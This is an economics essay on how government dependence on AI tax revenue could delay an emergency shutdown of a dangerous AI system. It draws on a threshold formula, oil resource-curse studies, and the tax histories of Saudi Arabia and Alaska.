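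Suppose a company pays a lawyer $100,000 and the treasury collects $40,000 of it in income and payroll taxes. If AI takes over the work and the AI's owner charges a monopoly price, most of the $100,000 becomes profit. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor, so the treasury might collect only $20,000. If competition instead pushes the price of AI down to its running cost, there is little profit to tax, and falling prices across the economy could reduce receipts further. Cheap AI would leave the lawyer's former clients with more to spend, but the treasury would recover only part of that in taxes.

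Even in the mildest scenario, where displaced workers find new jobs with similar pay, Price and Suresh expect a shock to federal revenue comparable to a recession. In the two scenarios where workers don't find new jobs, the government might also need to pay for a universal income or a similar program.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn 2026), from the Yale Budget Lab, projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, though less if the gains went to owners of capital instead of workers. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the tax base would erode only if labor's share of national income fell dramatically and for many years. Labor's share of US output has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century. ITIF also argues that most displaced workers will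 move into other occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology.

That share could fall without reducing total wages. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic, modeled an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labor's share drops from 60 to 45 percent, and economic growth reaches 15 percent a year. Two years of growth at that rate would almost offset the smaller share, leaving total wages about the same. In their modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. Their disagreement with RAND is therefore largely about how fast the economy will grow and how many displaced workers will find good jobs, and nobody yet has the data to settle either question.

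Even where AI produces large rents, a government may not be able to tax them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a computer model of 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and foreign owners, in which AI companies charge a markup equal to about an eighth of the economy's output. A country such as Britain, where customers buy AI from American or Chinese firms, pays that markup abroad as a license fee. Corporate taxes, robot taxes and token taxes raise little from it, but a levy on AI companies' local revenue and a tax withheld from the license fee as it leaves the country do capture it. Wossnig assumed the size of the markup and notes that AI developers don't expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030, so the model can help identify which taxes could reach such a rent but isn't evidence that the rent will exist.

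In the model's default case, foreigners end up owning about 70 percent of the capital in a country that imports its AI. If AI companies' pricing power grows as their products become essential, their markup could reach a quarter of output or more. The importing country's government would be much more like that of an oil importer than an oil exporter, and it would lose little AI revenue by restricting a foreign system.

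Even if AI has reduced a government's revenue overall, shutting it down could cause a large further loss, because the old revenue may come back slowly. Suppose AI has cut a government's annual wage-tax receipts from $80 billion to $50 billion, while taxes on AI companies bring in $20 billion, leaving the treasury $10 billion a year worse off. If the government suddenly withdrew the AI, companies would need months or years to rehire and retrain people. In the first year the treasury might lose the whole $20 billion and recover only $5 billion in wage taxes, a further loss of $15 billion.

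### Proposals to tax AI

Fear of losing labor taxes has already led to proposals to raise more government revenue from AI. In 2026 the investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the idea of a 3 percent levy on revenue from model use, and Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for an excise tax on the energy data centers use. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI called for taxes on automated labor and on investors' returns from AI. ITEP, a Washington tax policy research group, also lists public stakes in AI companies as an option for Congress.

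Critics doubt that a token tax would work. Dave Friedman points out that AI companies decide how their software splits text into tokens, so they could reduce the number of taxable tokens without changing the service. He also says the price per token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so any fixed charge would soon be either crushing or trivial. With these flaws, a token tax might not raise enough for a government to depend on. The Tax Foundation argues more generally against designing taxes around the most extreme forecasts and prefers reforms that would make sense however AI develops.

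In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing consumption as wages decline, while people are still the main consumers. They think governments would need to tax AI capital directly only in a much more extreme future, in which AI systems themselves consume a large share of what the economy produces. A broad consumption tax would still raise less if AI put people out of work, because people without incomes buy less. But the revenue would not disappear if a government switched off one AI system, since people would still buy food and clothes.

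Earmarked taxes on AI would create a much closer link. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, has proposed a 10 percent surcharge on token charges, with the revenue reserved for displaced workers. Under that plan, a government that withdrew a widely used AI system would cut off money for the workers that system had displaced.

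## When lost revenue would change an emergency decision

Fiscal dependence matters in an emergency only if it changes what a government does. Whether it does depends on how likely and how bad the disaster is, what a shutdown would cost the rest of the country, and how much of the lost revenue the treasury could replace. A simple formula, illustrated here with invented numbers, can combine these factors and help separate the reasonable part of a treasury's reluctance to accept a shutdown from the rest.

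Economists have built much more elaborate models of AI risk than the formula below. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reviews some of them, including Jones's work on how much existential risk to accept in return for growth, and Acemoglu and Lensman's on how fast to adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms. The formula leaves out growth and learning, but adds officials who care especially about their own budget.

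### The model

A government withdraws an AI system if

p × D > E + λF

Here p is the chance that the system will cause a disaster if it keeps running, and D is the damage that withdrawing it would avoid. E is the total economic loss from withdrawal, including harm to the hospitals and firms that use the system. F is the budget gap that the government cannot fill, and λ is the extra weight officials give to their own budget. If λ is 0, they count lost revenue only as part of E. If λ is 1, they count every dollar of the budget gap twice.

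The unfilled gap is

F = s × G × t × (1 − r)

where s is AI's share of the budget, G is annual government spending, t is the number of years without AI, and r is the part of the lost revenue that new taxes, borrowing or reserves can replace.

Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year and gets a quarter of it from AI. If it withdraws an AI system in an emergency, it expects to lose all of that revenue for one year and can replace 40 percent of it, which leaves a gap of 0.25 × 100 × 1 × 0.6, or $15 billion. Suppose also that withdrawal would cost the economy $20 billion and that a disaster would do $1,000 billion of damage. Officials who give their budget no extra weight (λ = 0) will withdraw the system once the chance of disaster passes 20/1,000, or 2 percent. Officials who add the full budget gap to the cost of withdrawal (λ = 1) will wait until it passes 35/1,000, or 3.5 percent.

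| Case | Unfilled gap (F) | Chance of disaster needed for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra weight on the budget (λ = 0) | $15 billion | 2 percent |
| Main example (λ = 1) | $15 billion | 3.5 percent |
| Government can replace 90 percent of the revenue | $2.5 billion | 2.25 percent |
| AI supplies 18 percent of revenue, the higher estimate for South Korea | $10.8 billion | 3.1 percent |
| AI supplies 0.6 percent, the higher estimate for the US federal government | $0.4 billion | 2.04 percent |

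At the US federal government's present exposure, the budget barely affects the decision.

In the main example, the treasury loses $25 billion before it replaces any of the revenue, which is more than the $20 billion the whole economy loses. The treasury can lose more than the economy if share prices fall across the industry, because investors who then put off selling owe no tax on their gains, even though the country produces as much as before.

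With λ at 1, the required chance of disaster rises by 75 percent, however large the disaster would be, because F is 75 percent of E. Revenue therefore distorts the decision most when a system earns the treasury a lot of money but does little for the rest of the country, as when a domestic company sells it mainly to foreign customers.

The length of the suspension matters too. If the losses build up evenly over the year, a two-week suspension would cost the economy about $0.8 billion and leave a gap of about $0.6 billion. If two weeks of study would settle whether the system was safe, a 0.13 percent chance of disaster would justify the suspension even with λ at 1. So the budget is a serious obstacle mainly when officials doubt the suspension will be short or fear share prices will not recover when it ends.

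### Why lost revenue is not a second loss

When a company pays $5 billion in tax, the money moves to the government, and the country as a whole is no richer or poorer. Economists call such a payment a transfer. Under *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public proposals, officials can either leave transfers out of a cost-benefit analysis or enter them as both a cost and a benefit, so that they cancel out.

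In the formula, E already includes the treasury's share of the income that a withdrawal destroys, so a minister who adds the lost tax to E counts it twice. Fiscal dependence therefore distorts the decision only through λ.

Governments have reason to look at their budgets separately because they have bills to pay. British officials prepare a financial case alongside the cost-benefit analysis. It always includes transfers and excludes wider social costs, so for a withdrawal it would list the lost tax but leave out most of the damage from a disaster. American practice sometimes openly gives the budget extra weight. According to *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a rule that saves the federal budget a substantial sum may be exempt from an executive order that limits new regulation.

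### When extra weight on the budget is reasonable

Some extra weight on lost revenue is justified, because replacing a dollar of it often costs the country more than a dollar. Taxes discourage work and investment, and governments and taxpayers spend money on collection and compliance. Economists call the total cost of raising one more dollar the marginal cost of public funds. Johansson and Kriström (2025), in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, write that it is often above one but can fall below it. In the 1950s, the economist William Vickrey calculated that covering the New York subway's deficit from city taxes would cost $1.30 per dollar.

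Norway's official guidance has put the marginal cost of public funds at 1.2 since 1997. Holtsmark and Bjertnæs (2015) reviewed that number for the finance ministry in *The size of the marginal cost of public funds* and found no firm ground for any single estimate. If 1.2 is roughly right, the $25 billion of lost revenue in the main example costs an extra $5 billion, whether the government raises other taxes or cuts programs that were worth what they cost to fund. The threshold should then rise from 2 to 2.5 percent. That extra cost would not justify officials in demanding 3.5 percent.

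The UK Treasury tells its officials not to count this cost in most appraisals, because ministers set departments' budgets before they choose individual projects. That reasoning would not apply to a large AI withdrawal, which would change the total amount the government can spend.

A λ of 1 would be reasonable if each dollar the government failed to replace had paid for something worth two dollars. That could happen if the government had to make cuts within weeks and could cut only payments such as pensions or hospital wages. With more time, it could borrow or find less valuable spending to cut.

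The economist Robert Barro made the case for borrowing in *On the Determination of the Public Debt* (1979). He assumed that the waste a tax causes rises faster than the tax. If the waste grows with the square of the tax rate, for instance, a rate of 20 percent one year and 30 percent the next causes 4 percent more waste than a steady 25 percent. A government should therefore keep its tax rate steady and borrow to cover temporary gaps, a policy known as tax smoothing.

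How much a government should borrow to cover a budget gap depends on how long the gap will last. In Barro's example, with a real interest rate of 5 percent and growth of 3.5 percent, the government borrows about 97 cents of each extra dollar it has to spend if the need lasts two years, and 93 cents if it lasts five. The same reasoning applies to a temporary loss of revenue. If the loss is permanent, borrowing only delays tax increases or spending cuts, so the government should start making them at once.

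Barro found that US federal debt after World War I broadly followed this pattern, although the government borrowed more in recessions than his theory implied. His *Notes on Optimal Debt Management* (1999) gives Britain's wartime borrowing from the late 1600s through World War I as the classic case. If a large government with good credit can borrow to pay for a war, it can probably borrow to cover a year without AI revenue.

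Not every government can borrow to cover a sudden loss of revenue. Barro's model applies to a large national government and ignores the possibility that taxpayers will move away, which a state or city has to consider. It also assumes that the debt is small enough for lenders not to worry about default. California cannot borrow as freely as South Korea, so it has more reason to worry about a sudden loss, and a country whose lenders already worry about default would have even more.

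Ministers would also have to decide before they knew how long the loss would last. A two-week suspension might become a permanent ban, and a finance ministry would probably plan for that possibility. Insurance could reduce this worry. Sargent, Wang and Yang (2024) added risk to Barro's model and concluded that a government should also trade securities linked to the size of the economy, to protect its budget from shocks. A government that depends on chipmakers' profits could in principle hold investments that gain value when chip shares fall, much as an oil exporter might build up reserves.

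### Why a treasury might want to withdraw

A disaster would also destroy tax revenue. The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but one who settles down and taxes the same people every year wants them to prosper, because he gets a share of what they earn. Olson called this an "encompassing interest". If a ruler collects a third of any increase in national income, he gains from spending another dollar on roads or public order as long as it raises that income by more than three dollars.

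The same logic applies to damage. Suppose the government in the main example collects a third of a national income of $300 billion. A disaster that costs the country $1,000 billion would then cost the treasury about $333 billion. Officials who give extra weight to their own budget ought to give it to this loss as well, so the condition for withdrawal becomes

p × (D + λD/3) > E + λF

When λ is 1, the threshold falls from 3.5 to about 2.6 percent. Even a treasury that considered only revenue would withdraw the system at 4.5 percent, because it would compare a certain loss of $15 billion with a chance of losing $333 billion.

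If withdrawal also cost the treasury a third of the economic loss, that selfish treasury would use the same 2 percent threshold as everyone else. It would lose a third of $20 billion by acting and risk a third of $1,000 billion by not acting, so the thirds cancel out. The distortion arises when the treasury's share of the loss from withdrawal exceeds its share of the loss from a disaster. This is likely when a government taxes AI heavily and the rest of the economy lightly.

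Olson himself described conditions under which the argument fails. A ruler who expects to be gone in a year has little reason to protect future income, and Olson thought that elected politicians may have even shorter horizons than the typical autocrat. Suppose the $1,000 billion of damage would be spread evenly over ten years and a minister counts only the first two. The threshold then rises from 2 to 10 percent with no extra weight on the budget, and from 3.5 to 17.5 percent with λ at 1. In this example, a short horizon raises the threshold more than fiscal dependence does.

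Pressure groups care even less about the wider damage. Olson estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's income-earning capacity, so it gains from a favor that costs society up to a hundred times what the group receives. An AI company that would lose $10 billion from a withdrawal and bear 1 percent of the damage from a disaster would have a financial reason to resist until the disaster was certain. If ministers rely on that company for advice as well as revenue, its narrow interest may influence the decision more than the treasury's broad one.

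A government's interest can also be too narrow when a danger crosses borders. If a rival country keeps a similar system running, withdrawing the system at home might avoid only half the damage, which would double the thresholds in the main example to 4 and 7 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals race to deploy advanced AI even when its expected benefits don't cover its expected damage. They race in a wider range of cases when the possible catastrophe is larger. A treasury's concern for its tax base would not stop the race, since each government would expect its rival to take the risk anyway.

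### Small and disputed chances

Every government in the table would withdraw the system if investigators put the chance of disaster at 20 percent, and none would at 0.5 percent. In the main example, extra weight on the budget changes the decision only when the chance is between 2 and 3.5 percent.

An emergency could easily fall inside that range when the evidence is unclear, even though the range looks narrow. Suppose three teams examine the logs of a suspect system and estimate the chance of disaster at 1, 3 and 6 percent. At their average of 3.3 percent, a government that gave its budget no extra weight would withdraw the system, while one with λ = 1 would leave it running.

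Experts differ by far more than that about the dangers of AI in general. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of a talk at Harvard, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend, and the questions and answer formats also differed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the wording of such questions can change the results substantially and that experts have no track record on advanced AI against which to check their judgment.

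These surveys don't supply the p in the formula, which is the chance that a particular system will cause a disaster if it keeps running. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes a little closer, because it covers a period of five years. Its panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But the paper counts both a loss of more than $100 billion and an event that kills more than a million people as catastrophes, and officials would weigh those outcomes very differently. They would also have to estimate how much of the risk came from the particular system. *Dark Speculation* (2025) quotes the observation that machine-learning researchers have no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk, so an official could defend a figure above or below 2 percent.

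### Bias in judging the danger

Financial interest may also influence the estimate of p. Officials could then delay because of revenue even if they left it out of the calculation and did the arithmetic correctly.

If a ministry finds the lowest of the three teams' estimates the most convincing and gives it 70 percent of the weight, with 20 percent for the middle one and 10 percent for the highest, the combined estimate is 1.9 percent instead of 3.3. That is below the 2 percent threshold, so the ministry leaves the system on. Lowering an estimate by 43 percent has the same effect as setting λ at 1. If officials did both, they would withdraw the system only when the true chance of disaster was above about 6 percent.

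Lost revenue could influence an emergency decision without anyone falsifying evidence, because officials decide which experts to consult, how many further tests to order and whether an ambiguous log counts as a warning. Official inquiries into opium in colonial Asia reached conclusions that favored opium revenue but presented them as judgments about the drug. Such influence is hard to prove because an honest expert could have reached the same conclusions.

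A rule against counting tax twice would not remove this bias, and the standard correction for biased appraisals could make it worse. Optimism bias is the tendency to underestimate a proposal's costs and overestimate its benefits, and the UK Treasury requires officials to adjust for it using errors in past forecasts. If officials proposed withdrawing an AI system, this adjustment would raise the estimated cost of withdrawal and reduce the estimated benefit, which is the damage avoided. The adjustment suits officials who favor their own projects too much, but a government that depends on AI revenue would be more likely to err toward doing nothing.

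## What cross-country studies show about oil money, taxation and accountability

How much lost revenue a government can replace in an emergency depends partly on whether it kept collecting other taxes while money was plentiful. Rentier-state theory predicts that governments with oil money tax their people less and, as a result, are less accountable to them. Researchers have tested both predictions on data from dozens of countries and still disagree about oil's effect on democracy, which looks small outside the Gulf monarchies. The evidence on taxes is firmer. For each extra dollar of oil revenue, governments tend to collect 20 to 30 cents less from other sources.

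### Ross's test

Until 2001, the claim that oil hinders democracy rested mostly on case studies of the Middle East, where there was little variation to compare because almost every government had been authoritarian since independence. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) tested the claim using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each government every year from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and measured oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of GDP. He then estimated how well a state's oil exports predicted its score five years later, controlling for its earlier score, income per person, Muslim share of the population and OECD membership.

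A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports, roughly the typical gap between a state and the average, lowered the predicted score by 0.49 points. States with fuel exports worth about 45 percent of GDP, such as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, lost about 1.5 points. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other farm products did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and pays governments little rent.

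Ross's model predicts much smaller losses of democracy in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if income per person started at $800, but by only 0.16 points if it started at $8,000. South Korea and the United States are far richer than that, so even the founding study of the political resource curse gives little reason to expect AI money to make them less democratic.

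Ross also tried to measure how much of oil's effect on democracy came from low taxes. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and adding that share to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. In similar tests, government spending accounted for about 7 percent of the effect and military spending for about 6 percent. The link between taxes and democracy disappeared when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier. He inferred that people respond to a tax increase right away or not at all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that untaxed citizens slowly lose the habit of making demands.

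A more serious problem appears in a footnote to the article. When Ross reran the model with fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time, oil and minerals no longer had a significant effect. His main result therefore came mostly from differences between countries, and oil states may differ from other states in many ways besides oil.

### Two centuries of data

In their critique, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that some lasting feature of a country could cause both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. For instance, a state too weak to support other industries might end up dependent on oil and ruled by a dictator. They collected records for up to 163 countries, going back to 1800, and followed each country over time.

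One cross-country study found no resource curse. In its main model, oil had a slightly positive effect on democracy. The study also plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on resources. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in 8 of them and rise in 19, and the other 26 had no clear pattern.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) replied using Haber and Menaldo's own data. Before 1918, no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries provide little evidence about oil's effects. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the profits. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil keeps rulers in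 power by filling the treasury, its effect should appear only after that change.

Andersen and Ross found that oil income was linked to slower democratization only after 1980, as they had expected. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at nearly the same rate, about 1.7 percent a year. Between 1981 and 2002, the rate was 3.70 percent a year for countries without oil and 1.56 percent for countries with it. Over 22 years, those rates imply a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic without oil and a 29 percent chance with it.

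They also objected to comparing oil states only with their own past. Those states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence against a curse. But states without oil democratized much more, so oil may still have held the others back.

Even in their reply, Andersen and Ross find a modest effect. If the effect began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They estimate that oil explains at most 0.34 percent of the changes in democracy within countries since 1945, although the figure is higher for the oil-rich dictatorships alone.

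Andersen and Ross's results are weakest for the share of government revenue that comes from resources, which is the measure closest to fiscal dependence. Haber and Menaldo had that figure for only 18 countries. In Andersen and Ross's five-year model, a larger share was associated with slightly more democracy before 1980 and almost no difference afterward. They give these tests less weight because the sample is small and because a revenue share doesn't measure how much money a ruler has to spend.

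If Andersen and Ross are right, an industry's profits begin to affect politics only when the state gets hold of them. AI companies and chipmakers still keep most of their profits, as oil companies did before the 1970s, but a large public stake or a much heavier tax would change that.

### Which countries changed

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 countries one at a time because averages can hide opposite results in different countries. They used the synthetic control method, which uses a weighted mix of other countries to estimate what would have happened to each country without an oil discovery. For example, if a country's record before the discovery resembled a mix of 60 percent one neighbor and 40 percent another, the same mix provides the estimate for the years after it. They then repeated the exercise for countries without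 a discovery to see how large a gap between the actual record and the estimate could arise by chance.

Masi and Ricciuti studied what happened in 12 countries after new oil discoveries peaked and began to decline. On average, the countries ended up 8 percent less democratic than their artificial twins. India and Colombia, which were already strong democracies, did not change significantly, and Gabon went through a period of political reform. Masi and Ricciuti suspect that rulers who expect less new oil try harder to keep others away from what remains, unless democratic institutions stop them.

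A fall in production may have a different effect. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows 36 countries past their peak year of production, which usually comes well after the peak of discoveries. Fifteen years after peak production, their average democracy score was about nine percentage points above its earlier trend. Rulers may tighten control when they expect money to run short, then lose control when it does.

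Brock Smith's *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013) studied countries that were not rich in resources before they made major discoveries. Income per person and education rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions weakened.

Benjamin Smith and David Waldner think the political curse is confined largely to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that oil producers' politics have differed widely by region since the early 1980s. Latin American producers became democratic, while Middle Eastern ones stayed autocratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy and then stalled, and Southeast Asian producers split between democracy and autocracy. Smith and Waldner also suggest that oil has helped some new democracies survive. In Ross's first study, the effect of oil shrank by about 60 percent once he controlled for whether a state was on the Arabian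 Peninsula, which hints at the same regional pattern.

Smith and Waldner also doubt the evidence from the Arabian cases because of survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted long enough to enter the data. Oil helped small Gulf principalities become independent countries, while similar places without oil became parts of larger neighbors. Researchers can therefore observe oil-rich monarchies such as Kuwait and Qatar, but not the monarchies without oil that might have existed beside them. A related article, *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, reports that oil's effect on the survival of autocracies becomes negligible after a correction for this bias.

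### What the designs can establish

Reverse causation is a problem because politics also affects how much oil a country appears to have. Ross's early measure, oil exports divided by GDP, rises when the rest of the economy does badly. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, and one has a GDP of $20 billion and the other $100 billion, the first looks five times as reliant, but bad government may be why its economy is so small. Oil income per person avoids that problem, but Andersen and Ross acknowledge that companies invest more in drilling in rich democracies. Masi and Ricciuti preferred the size and timing of discoveries because these depend more on geology, although companies still choose where to look.

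There are also few oil states to study. Only 11 countries produced significant amounts of oil from 1960 through the end of the period Andersen and Ross examined, and six of those border the Persian Gulf. Adding years gives researchers more observations of the same few countries, whose politics in one year depend heavily on their politics the year before.

Together, the studies indicate that after about 1980, oil money probably helped some existing dictatorships last longer and did little visible harm to established democracies. None of the researchers measured whether a government gave up revenue to prevent harm. Democracy scores are only indirect evidence on that question, because they indicate whether citizens could punish a government that waited too long to act.

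### How much other revenue oil money displaces

A government that receives an extra dollar from oil can spend it, save it or use it to lower taxes. A 2015 study by James, cited in Masi, Savoia and Sen's *Is there a fiscal resource curse?* (2024), found that an extra dollar of resource revenue led American states to spend 43 cents more, save 32 cents more and collect 25 cents less from other sources.

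International estimates are similar. *Natural resource endowments and the domestic revenue effort* (Bornhorst, Gupta and Thornton, 2009) found that each extra dollar of oil and gas revenue reduced other government revenue by about 20 cents in 30 producing countries. *Resource Blessing, Revenue Curse?* (Crivelli and Gupta, 2014) estimated a loss of about 30 cents per dollar in 35 resource-rich countries between 1992 and 2009. Most of that loss was in taxes on goods and services, especially value-added tax (VAT), with smaller losses in taxes on company profits and trade.

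Suppose a country's oil revenue rises by $40 billion a year and other taxes fall by 20 to 30 percent of that amount, or $8 billion to $12 billion. The treasury still gains at least $28 billion a year. If the oil money then stops, the treasury loses the whole $40 billion, and its other taxes bring in $8 billion to $12 billion less than they would have without the oil. Bornhorst and his coauthors warn of significant adjustment costs when a country has to return to higher taxes after its oil runs out.

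South Korea's corporate tax receipts should be about 132 trillion won higher in 2027 than in 2025. If the government eventually responded as the oil producers did, it would collect 26 trillion to 40 trillion won less in other taxes, equal to 15 to 22 percent of the income tax it expects that year. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates come from countries that sell oil and minerals, and a government that expects the chip boom to end has less reason to cut taxes permanently.

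Researchers disagree about whether better government prevents displacement. In an earlier version of their study, *Natural Resource Endowments, Governance, and the Domestic Revenue Effort*, Thornton, Bornhorst and Gupta (2008) found that the 20 percent offset did not vary with a country's governance scores. Masi and her coauthors reached a different result for 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015. They measured the share of non-resource tax revenue that came from taxes on income and profits, which are harder to collect than most others. Where the executive faced almost no constraints, a one-percentage-point increase in the share of national wealth held in oil, gas, coal and minerals reduced that income-tax share by about 0.61 points. Where parliaments, courts or other bodies could check the executive, they found no significant effect. *Good institutions and tax revenue outcomes in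 resource-rich countries*, which compares 12 measures of institutional quality, also reports that constraints on the executive reduce the loss.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Thornton and his coauthors looked at how much money came in, whereas Masi, Savoia and Sen tried to measure the state's ability to collect a difficult tax. American states, whose legislatures and courts constrain their governors, still collected 25 cents less in other revenue for each extra dollar of resource revenue. James found that they did so by lowering tax rates, which need not weaken a state's ability to collect taxes.

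### How tax capacity decays

A government that cuts its income tax from 20 to 10 percent can reverse the cut within a year, because employers still report wages and the tax office still knows who owes what. Lost tax capacity takes much longer to restore. Capacity usually decays gradually, through steps that each seem sensible at the time.

Tax exemptions often come first. Suppose a country has 10 million income taxpayers, and the poorest 6 million pay only 10 percent of the tax. A government with plenty of oil money can exempt all 6 million at little cost and with great political benefit. But most of these taxpayers then no longer file returns, and the remaining minority will ask why only they still have to pay.

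The tax office then has less to do, so the finance ministry moves its auditors to other work and stops spending on computers and inspections. After ten years, the lists of employers, addresses and property values are out of date, and many of the officials who knew how to spot a false return have retired. Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson showed in a formal model that a government expecting future resource revenue has less reason to invest in tax administration. Masi and colleagues also cite McGuirk, who argues that leaders deliberately reduce tax enforcement when resource rents rise, because people who pay less tax put less pressure on them.

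Where there is no income tax, people take on mortgages they can afford only if they keep their whole salary, and employers set wages on the same assumption. Even a modest new tax then feels like a pay cut. A government that has gone decades without taxing its citizens also has little experience persuading them to pay.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia had a functioning tax administration before its oil boom. *The Price of Wealth*, by the political scientist Kiren Chaudhry, traces how Saudi Arabia and Yemen built their state and market institutions and how money from abroad later transformed them. During the 1970s the Saudi government stopped collecting many taxes and dismantled much of the network of offices that collected them. In 1975 it dropped the income tax on foreign employees.

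When oil income fell in the 1980s, the government tried to bring that tax back. It announced the plan in January 1988 and withdrew it that month after an outcry from foreign professionals, many of whom threatened to leave. Hospitals, banks and oil installations depended on these workers, who had accepted their salaries expecting to pay no tax.

Saudi Arabia introduced a general consumption tax, a 5 percent VAT, only in January 2018, more than three years after oil prices began another steep fall. It first had to agree on a common VAT framework with the other Gulf monarchies, pass a law, register businesses and teach them to issue tax invoices. Companies with annual sales above 1 million riyals (about $267,000) had to take part from the start, and smaller ones had most of another year to prepare.

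In May 2020, with oil revenue falling during the pandemic, the government announced that it would triple the rate to 15 percent from July 1. The change took seven weeks. Businesses were already registered and filing returns, so they only had to charge a different percentage.

Saudi Arabia did not gain an elected parliament with the new tax, so it offers little support for the idea that taxation brings representation. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy. But the VAT increase suggests that an authoritarian government can replace some revenue quickly if it already has a system for collecting the tax.

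### Alaska

Alaska repealed its personal income tax in 1980, after drillers discovered North America's largest oil field at Prudhoe Bay, on state-owned land. It is the only American state ever to have done so, according to Carl Davis (2020), in *Talking Taxes in Alaska*. An earlier law had already fully exempted most individual taxpayers, according to the findings in a 1980 repeal bill, the Alaska Legislature's *CS for House Bill No. 1042 (Rules)*. The bill also provided for refunds of the tax people had paid for 1979.

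In September 1980 the Alaska Department of Revenue sent legislators estimates of the cost of suspending the income tax instead of repealing it, which would have left the law in place. A few weeks earlier its enforcement director, Fred Boetsch, had written a *Contingency Plan for Income Tax Repeal* (1980). He expected the workload from individual taxpayers to shrink sooner if the repeal took effect earlier, and he planned to collect old tax debts by deducting them from the dividends the state intended to pay residents from its oil savings fund.

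Oil paid for almost everything for the next three decades. At the most recent peak, in 2012, production taxes brought in $6.15 billion and rents and royalties another $2.04 billion, according to the Alaska Policy Forum's *Navigating Alaska's Fiscal Crisis*. Then oil prices fell. Fortune's *This State is Considering Its First Income Tax in 35 Years* (2015) reported that oil had supplied 90 percent of the general fund and that the state expected a $3.5 billion shortfall. Governor Bill Walker proposed an income tax equal to 6 percent of each Alaskan's federal income tax, but the legislature did not pass it. In 2017 the state House approved a different income tax, and the Senate voted it down. Alaska still had no income tax when Davis (2021), in *Income Tax Discussion Continues in Alaska*, analyzed several flat-rate proposals for a legislative committee. The state still has a large savings fund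 to fall back on.

The main obstacle to an income tax in Alaska was a lack of votes rather than the difficulty of administering it. The sponsor statement for an earlier bill, Representative Carl Moses's *HB 10*, estimated that an income tax would raise more than $200 million a year and cost nearly $3 million to run, or about 1.5 cents per dollar collected. The cost would be low because Alaskans already file federal returns, which the state could use to calculate what they owed. Unlike Saudi Arabia in the 1980s, Alaska could have started collecting fairly soon.

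A tax of the kind Moses proposed would also have raised too little. Even if it had raised twice his estimate by 2015, it would have covered only about a ninth of the shortfall. The Tax Foundation calculates that Alaska would need income-tax burdens three times as high as California's to get the same share of its revenue from income tax as the average state does. Decades of oil money had paid for a level of spending that residents' incomes could not easily support.

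### An income tax that withers while AI pays

AI could weaken an income tax in two ways. Voters would want some of the new revenue as tax cuts, as they did in Alaska. If AI also displaced workers, there would be fewer wages to tax, and exempting people on low incomes would be humane and cost the government very little. Most adults could end up no longer filing a return without the government ever deciding to abolish the tax.

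The withdrawal formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on an emergency decision. In the main example, the government can replace 40 percent of the lost revenue, and officials who count the remaining gap as an extra cost act once the chance of disaster reaches 3.5 percent. If years of neglect mean the government can replace only 20 percent, the gap grows from $15 billion to $20 billion and the threshold rises to 4 percent. If it can replace nothing, the threshold is 4.5 percent. The threshold rises because their predecessors' tax cuts made the same decision more expensive, not because the officials are more reckless.

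No tax increase would bring in much money within two weeks, so a government would have to borrow or use reserves to cover the start of an emergency. Tax capacity still matters then, because lenders want to know how the government will repay them. A government that can raise an existing tax next quarter can borrow on better terms than one that first has to find out where people work.

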